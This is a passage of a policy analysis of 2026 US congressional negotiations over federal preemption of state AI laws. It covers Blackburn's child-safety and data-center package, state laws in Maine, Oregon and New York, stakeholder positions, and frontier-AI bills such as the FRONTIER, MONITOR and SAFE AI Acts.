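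Title XI of Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would have given the pledge some legal force. The energy secretary would have made agreements with data-center owners to protect consumers from rate increases and other "adverse impacts of data center development", according to her office's summary. An owner that refused would have lost any federal incentives the secretary identified, but one that did not need them could have refused with little consequence. The summary does not list what an agreement must contain.

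Blackburn's December proposal was stricter. Her office said it would make data center operators pay the full cost of their energy and water infrastructure, "with no impact on ratepayers". That would have been a much better replacement for state rules than an agreement of unknown strength.

Blackburn's March summary mentions no preemption of state law on data centers. But it also omits the preemption clause in KOSA, so Title XI could still contain one. Still, the draft's separate sections on state law concern children's safety, AI liability and general law. If the June bill did preempt state law on electricity rates, it probably went further than the March draft.

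### Maine's vetoed pause

Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause data-center construction, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, so the June package had no Maine moratorium to override. The remaining question is whether the package would have let legislators enact one later.

If the package preempted only conflicting state laws, states could still have paused data center construction. An agreement about electricity costs does not give a company a right to build in Maine, for example, so a pause there would not have made anyone break federal law.

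Preemption by subject would have been harder to predict. Maine could have argued that it was regulating construction, not electricity rates. If the legislative record supported it, a developer would have replied that legislators wanted the pause partly to protect customers from higher bills. The developer's position would have been stronger if Congress had kept Title XI's reference to the adverse impacts of data-center development, because that phrase covers much more than rates and could include noise, water use and the loss of farmland, which are common reasons for restricting where people build.

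The White House's zoning exception might not have protected a statewide pause either. Zoning usually determines where something may be built, whereas Maine's bill would have temporarily stopped construction. A town that excluded data centers from certain districts would have had a stronger claim to the exception. Under a broad clause, Maine's best argument would have been that a pause on all data centers is not an AI law, since many of them store files or run ordinary websites. The White House could have answered that AI developers need data centers to train large models.

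State Representative Melanie Sachs, who led the effort to pass the bill, heard Blackburn describe her proposal in June and responded that "there's no such thing as a light touch for preemption". She told the conference that people in Maine were now asking local officials about data centers, which had not happened before.

### Oregon's electricity charges

Oregon's POWER Act, passed in 2025, is a more direct test because it concerns electricity bills. It applies to developments that use more than 20 megawatts and requires that their charges "reflect the true costs of their electric service", according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ratepayer protection pledge*.

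Oregon's law would have survived conflict preemption because a company could pay the state's rates and also sign an agreement with the energy secretary. The law might not have survived if an agreement had promised the company a particular way of dividing costs, but nothing in Blackburn's summary suggests that the secretary could override a state's rates.

If states could not legislate on high electric rates, as Blackburn said, Oregon's law would have been in serious danger because, like Title XI, it aims to stop large users from shifting their costs to other customers. Without that binding rule, Oregon residents would have depended on agreements that data-center owners could decline. Oregon would have kept its law if the final bill had dropped Title XI and preemption had covered only what was in the bill.

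A broad clause aimed at AI might have posed less of a threat to Oregon's act. The act's threshold depends on how much power a facility uses, regardless of what its computers do, so the state could have argued that the act does not regulate AI. The White House also wanted Congress to protect residential customers from these costs, and overriding Oregon's act without an equally strong federal rule would have undermined that aim.

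California was considering legislation on the same subject. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the consumer group Utility Reform Network, told the Associated Press that companies signing the federal pledge were opposing state efforts to make them keep their promises. Broadband Breakfast carried his remarks in July, when the White House was extending the pledge to governors and utilities. The extension suggests the administration still needed the states' cooperation on electricity costs.

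Congress had other ways to act without excluding the states. A House committee voted 52–0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to Missoula Current. Under that bill, state regulators would have to consider requiring data centers to pay for their own electricity and infrastructure, but could decide whether to adopt the standards. In February, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the GRID Act, a stricter federal rule. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), it would require new data centers that need at least 20 megawatts to get their power from outside the grid and give existing ones ten years to switch.

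### Reports on jobs lost to AI

Title II of the March draft would have required public companies, federal agencies and some private companies to report every quarter on how AI affected jobs. CFO Dive (2026), a business news site, said the reports would cover layoffs and changes in roles, and that each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The government and private individuals could have sued to enforce the requirement. The Labor Department would have compiled the results for Congress and the public.

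New York already collects some of this information. Since March 2025, its labor department has asked employers that file mass-layoff notices whether automation, including AI, contributed to the job cuts. A company could answer that question and also report to the federal government, so conflict preemption would have left the state requirement in place.

If Congress had barred states from legislating on job loss, New York might have had to drop the question about AI from its layoff notice while keeping the rest. The notice is general law because it applies to large layoffs whatever their cause, but the question singles out automation. The same problem arises with the AI notice rule in Illinois's HB 3773. Under a broad clause, New York could have argued that answering one more question on a form it already requires is not an "undue burden".

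Title II would have produced more information about the companies it covered than New York's form did, because it required regular reports even without a mass layoff. But if New York could no longer ask about AI's role in layoffs, a private company outside the federal program might not have reported that role to anyone.

The White House might have resisted Title II. Its March framework called for federal studies of how AI changes work and for "non-regulatory methods" of training workers, but did not propose requiring employers to file reports. If negotiators had removed Title II but still barred states from regulating AI-related job loss, neither the federal government nor the states would have required companies to disclose which layoffs AI had caused.

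## Who wanted which scope, and what became of the package

Blackburn and the White House could not settle the scope of preemption on their own, because the package also needed Democratic votes in the Senate and a majority in the House. Opposition from child-safety groups or technology companies could have prevented it from getting either. These groups disagreed about how many state laws to override and what Congress should pass in return.

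### The White House case for one national standard

In November 2025, President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation and weaken the United States in the race to develop advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*.

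Officials who held this view had little reason to want a narrow clause. If Congress had overridden only state laws on children and digital replicas, AI developers would still have had to follow California's rules on catastrophic risk, and employers would still have had to follow Illinois's rules on hiring software.

Differences among state AI laws burden companies more on some subjects than on others. Chatbot operators face different notice rules in California and New York. New York had already rewritten its frontier-model act to match most of California's, so a developer could use nearly the same safety plan in both states.

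Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, whose AI bill had died in the state House, replied that preempting states "without enacting a sensible federal framework is just an amnesty for Big Tech". His objection fits the broad clause the White House sought in March, which offered no federal replacement for state rules on hiring software or catastrophic risk. It is weaker against Blackburn's version, which would have set federal rules on the subjects it barred states from regulating.

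Zweifel-Keegan reported that John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, favored a preemptive AI bill but warned that many senators were concerned about "not trampling state's rights".

The states kept legislating in the meantime. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier-model law, SB 315, on 6 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so it was not yet law when Trahan's office listed it alongside California's and New York's laws in June.

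### Child-safety groups and their conditions

Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption must "always be scoped to" the protections in the federal bill. He and his colleagues would oppose a broader clause because it would "preempt far more than what you protect".

Cochrane's test allows subject-matter scope if Congress provides real protections on each subject it preempts. The points White House officials presented on 8 June failed that test on chatbots because they would have overridden state GUARD Acts without enacting a federal one.

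Lau and colleagues reported that in July ParentsSOS, a group of parents who have lost children to online harms, asked the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee to take up KOSA unchanged, with its duty of care and its protections for state law. That would have meant conflict scope, and New York could have kept its parental-consent rule for personalized feeds. Under Cochrane's position, the state might have lost that rule if KOSA's own protections were strong enough.

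Bereaved parents had little access to the talks. One parent whose child died by suicide told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had not included them. The groups it did brief included some willing to give up state laws in exchange for federal ones, so their reactions were a poor guide to how the wider movement would respond.

Some advocates wanted to add the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography sites verify users' ages. One source thought this would help the package in the House. A Cygnal poll commissioned by the American Principles Project, which was pressing for stronger federal rules, found that 81% of Americans supported such checks. Under subject-matter scope, however, adding the act could have overridden the age-verification laws that many states already have. Advocates also complained that preemption language had weakened the House version of the SCREEN Act, and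 many conservatives preferred a separate bill from Senator Jim Banks of Indiana.

### What the technology companies stood to gain

Apple, Meta, Google and xAI did not publicly explain what they wanted from the White House meetings. The best evidence of their aims is each company's position on the bills in the package and on state laws.

Apple and Google opposed the App Store Accountability Act, while Meta had lobbied for it in Congress and in the states. The act would have made app stores do much of the age checking, and Meta might also have used the act's preemption clause against state age-check laws for social media.

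Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA on 16 June, according to a Fight for the Future statement reproduced in The Nexus of Privacy. The advocacy group linked the change to reports that the White House would combine KOSA with AI preemption and the app-store bill. Mitchell reported the same motive and noted that the app-store bill could move some liability for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google.

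An advocate who had worked on KOSA took Meta's reversal as a warning that the bill had been weakened. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Fight for the Future listed Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest as already supporting KOSA, so a company could back the bill without expecting preemption in return. Meta had another reason to back it if the package would also have overridden stricter state laws.

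xAI had more to gain from broad preemption. It was suing Colorado over algorithmic discrimination, which none of the three named measures covered. A package limited to those measures would have left xAI to continue its case against the state.

Not all AI companies wanted states excluded. Anthropic argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly", and it had also backed successively stronger state bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. Jung cited Anthropic's argument as a sign that the private sector was souring on preemption, though one company is thin evidence of a trend. OpenAI favored what it called "reverse federalism", which meant persuading states to adopt a common baseline. If enough of them did, state laws would vary less even without an act of Congress.

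### Free-speech objections and the case for separate bills

Free-speech critics objected mainly to what Congress would enact in exchange for preemption. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warned that KOSA would give the FTC broad power to hold platforms accountable for lawful speech, according to The Next Web. It also argued that age verification would effectively end anonymous use of the internet.

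The objection about anonymity applies more clearly to the app-store bill, because KOSA does not itself require age checks. The objection about speech is harder to answer. KOSA's supporters say its duty of care concerns design features such as endless scroll, but recommendation algorithms are also design features, and they determine which speech people see. The FTC could therefore influence what platforms show by regulating how they choose it.

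The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that preemption on these terms would be a "Pyrrhic victory" and urged the administration to abandon the package. It expected preemption to require more concessions as child-safety groups asked for more federal rules.

Cochrane told the Daily Signal in the spring that KOSA and the GUARD Act might have enough support to pass both chambers if Congress took them out of Blackburn's larger draft. His view gave child-safety advocates a reason to consider ITIF's proposal for separate bills because, if he was right, states would be giving up their laws under the package for federal protections that Congress might have passed anyway.

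Blackburn had reason to doubt that it would. The Senate passed KOSA as part of a package in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the package died in the House amid opposition from Republican leaders, as Tech Policy Press recounted. The White House could put pressure on those leaders that Blackburn could not.

### The dispute over KOSA's duty of care

The House version of KOSA left out the Senate's duty of care and emphasized parental controls more. The House passed it as part of the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, defended it as a "workable compromise". Blackburn said that without a duty of care, companies would keep putting profit before children's safety.

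More than 100 groups had already asked Guthrie's committee to abandon its approach because it lacked the duty, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote KOSA with Blackburn, called the House bill "dead in the Senate".

The effect of omitting a duty of care depended on the scope of preemption. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that states could still impose one under the KIDS Act's own preemption clause. But if negotiators had put the House version of KOSA into a package with subject-matter scope, platforms would have owed minors no general duty of care under federal law, and states could not have created one. Cochrane had predicted in the spring that House leaders would try to trade minimal standards for broad preemption.

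Blackburn therefore had good reason to insist on the Senate text once her office had agreed to bar states from regulating the subject. By 24 June she had gotten the White House to signal support for the duty, but the administration still had to persuade the House to accept it.

### Democratic votes in the Senate

Blumenthal told reporters in late June, "Preemption should not be a part of it, period." He probably meant that KOSA should not be used to override state AI laws or stronger protections for children, because KOSA, his own bill, itself preempts state laws that conflict with it.

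Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the House's preemption language would have prevented landmark social media cases in California. Pallone replied that the language was meant to preserve stronger state laws. The text the House passed supports Pallone's reading, because it expressly protects injury and product-liability suits. Cantwell's concern would have been more justified under a package that barred state laws on children's online safety and had no similar exception.

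She and Blumenthal also worried that Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, would adopt the House version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*. Cantwell complained that nobody on the committee knew what Cruz would propose.

Jung wrote that Cantwell and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, supported a uniform national standard through the Future of AI Innovation Act. Their bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation help federal agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argued that agencies could then occupy the field of AI regulation and displace state law by implication. That seems unlikely, because voluntary practices would leave much for states to regulate.

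Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer supported passing AI legislation but saw little room for it in the legislative calendar. Zweifel-Keegan thought Schumer might prefer to wait until after the November elections, when Democrats expected to be in a stronger position. In the House, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs a commission on AI, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. Her commission had rejected even the three-year preemption in the Obernolte–Trahan draft as a basis for talks.

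Other senators sought another way to pass child-safety bills. Axios reported that Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the leaders of the Judiciary Committee, had filed measures on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material as amendments to the annual defense bill. The amendments would let Congress act on those subjects without accepting Blackburn's terms for state AI laws.

### The promised bill after June

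Blackburn had not introduced her bill by 21 July, six weeks after her office confirmed the talks. Cruz said that day that if she introduced it, "it's my intention to mark it up", and that he expected to support it, according to NAMIC (2026), a trade association of mutual insurers. NAMIC described his remarks as a pivot from his earlier stance.

NAMIC called the preemption language in Blackburn's bill "narrowly focused". That description leaves unclear whether states could have kept stricter laws on children, because "narrow" could describe either a clause that overrode only state laws conflicting with federal law or one that barred all state laws on a few subjects.

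The White House had not endorsed the bill either. Cruz was reportedly considering 29 July for a committee session on AI bills. IAPP wrote that the administration's approval was likely the last step before he could confidently bring the package forward. Five weeks earlier, Mitchell's sources had expected the president to take a position within days.

According to Stan, Cruz canceled the AI session, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On 5 August his committee approved KOSA by voice vote (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety*, 2026). The committee probably did not attach the AI preemption deal, since Blumenthal, who had rejected preemption in June, joined Blackburn in calling the vote "a major victory".

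It is unclear whether Blackburn introduced the combined bill later in the year, but senators had begun to handle its parts separately. In September, she tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on its own, without preemption, an approach close to what ITIF had recommended, but the attempt failed.

The dispute with the House continued after committee approval of KOSA. NAMIC had warned in July that the two chambers would struggle to agree on a compromise before the end of the year. As the Senate entered its last week before the midterm elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass by then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

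### Blackburn's campaign for governor

Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee throughout the negotiations. In June Zweifel-Keegan wrote that a legislative victory and an endorsement from Trump would both help her at home. Trump had not chosen between her and Representative John Rose. She therefore had reasons to finish a deal quickly and to keep it acceptable to the White House.

Blackburn won the Republican primary on 6 August, the day after the committee approved KOSA, with 43.5% of the vote and no endorsement from Trump (Wheeler, *Marsha Blackburn Cruises To Big Primary Win In Tennessee Gov Fight*). In November she won the general election by 45.5% to 43% (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*).

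There is no direct evidence that the campaign delayed the package. The campaign may have taken some of her time, and winning the primary removed one reason to hurry. But the disagreements over scope and the duty of care would have held up the bill even if she had not been running. Her victory matters more for what happens next, because she will leave the Senate in January.

### The Senate draft and the frontier bills

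By September a different group of senators was negotiating preemption. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to the Reuters report that Stan relayed. The bill would also let companies go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block a model.

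The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but the report did not specify how many. If the preemption clause covered only catastrophic risk, it would have threatened the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois but left state rules on chatbots and hiring in place. That would have met Cochrane's condition better than the June White House points did, because Congress would have regulated the same subject it took from the states. A clause covering all state AI laws would not have met the condition.

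The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. They were still discussing how much power the government should have, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Her participation shows that at least one senior Democrat would negotiate over a bill that included preemption if Congress offered strong safety rules in return.

Cantwell proposed her own framework for frontier AI that fall. In October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, argued that any such framework must preempt state law because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

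The leading bills in Congress took the opposite approach to state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared three major frontier proposals and found that none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of AI models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main federal provisions | Effect on state law | Latest reported status |
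|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's June package | KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification | Closes the subjects it covers, according to her office | Not introduced by 21 July |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks; power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws, to an unreported extent | No public text in mid-September |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations and power to block models, but no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Before Congress in December |
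| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Before Congress in December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Discussion draft in December |

The FRONTIER Act shows the clearest change. Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced it in July, a month after Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. By December, Trahan's revised version would have left stronger state laws in force. That version set no binding safety standards, so overriding California's would have been hard to justify.

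Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would impose stricter federal controls and still let states go further. Their sponsors therefore did not accept the idea behind the June talks, that states should give up authority in return for federal protection. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so state laws would provide protection in the meantime.

Despite these three bills, preemption still had supporters, including Thune and Cruz, who had been working on a separate draft. Any of these proposals that this Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Blackburn leaves the Senate that month, and Klobuchar is also leaving after winning Minnesota's election for governor, so both attempts at a deal on state AI laws will need new negotiators.
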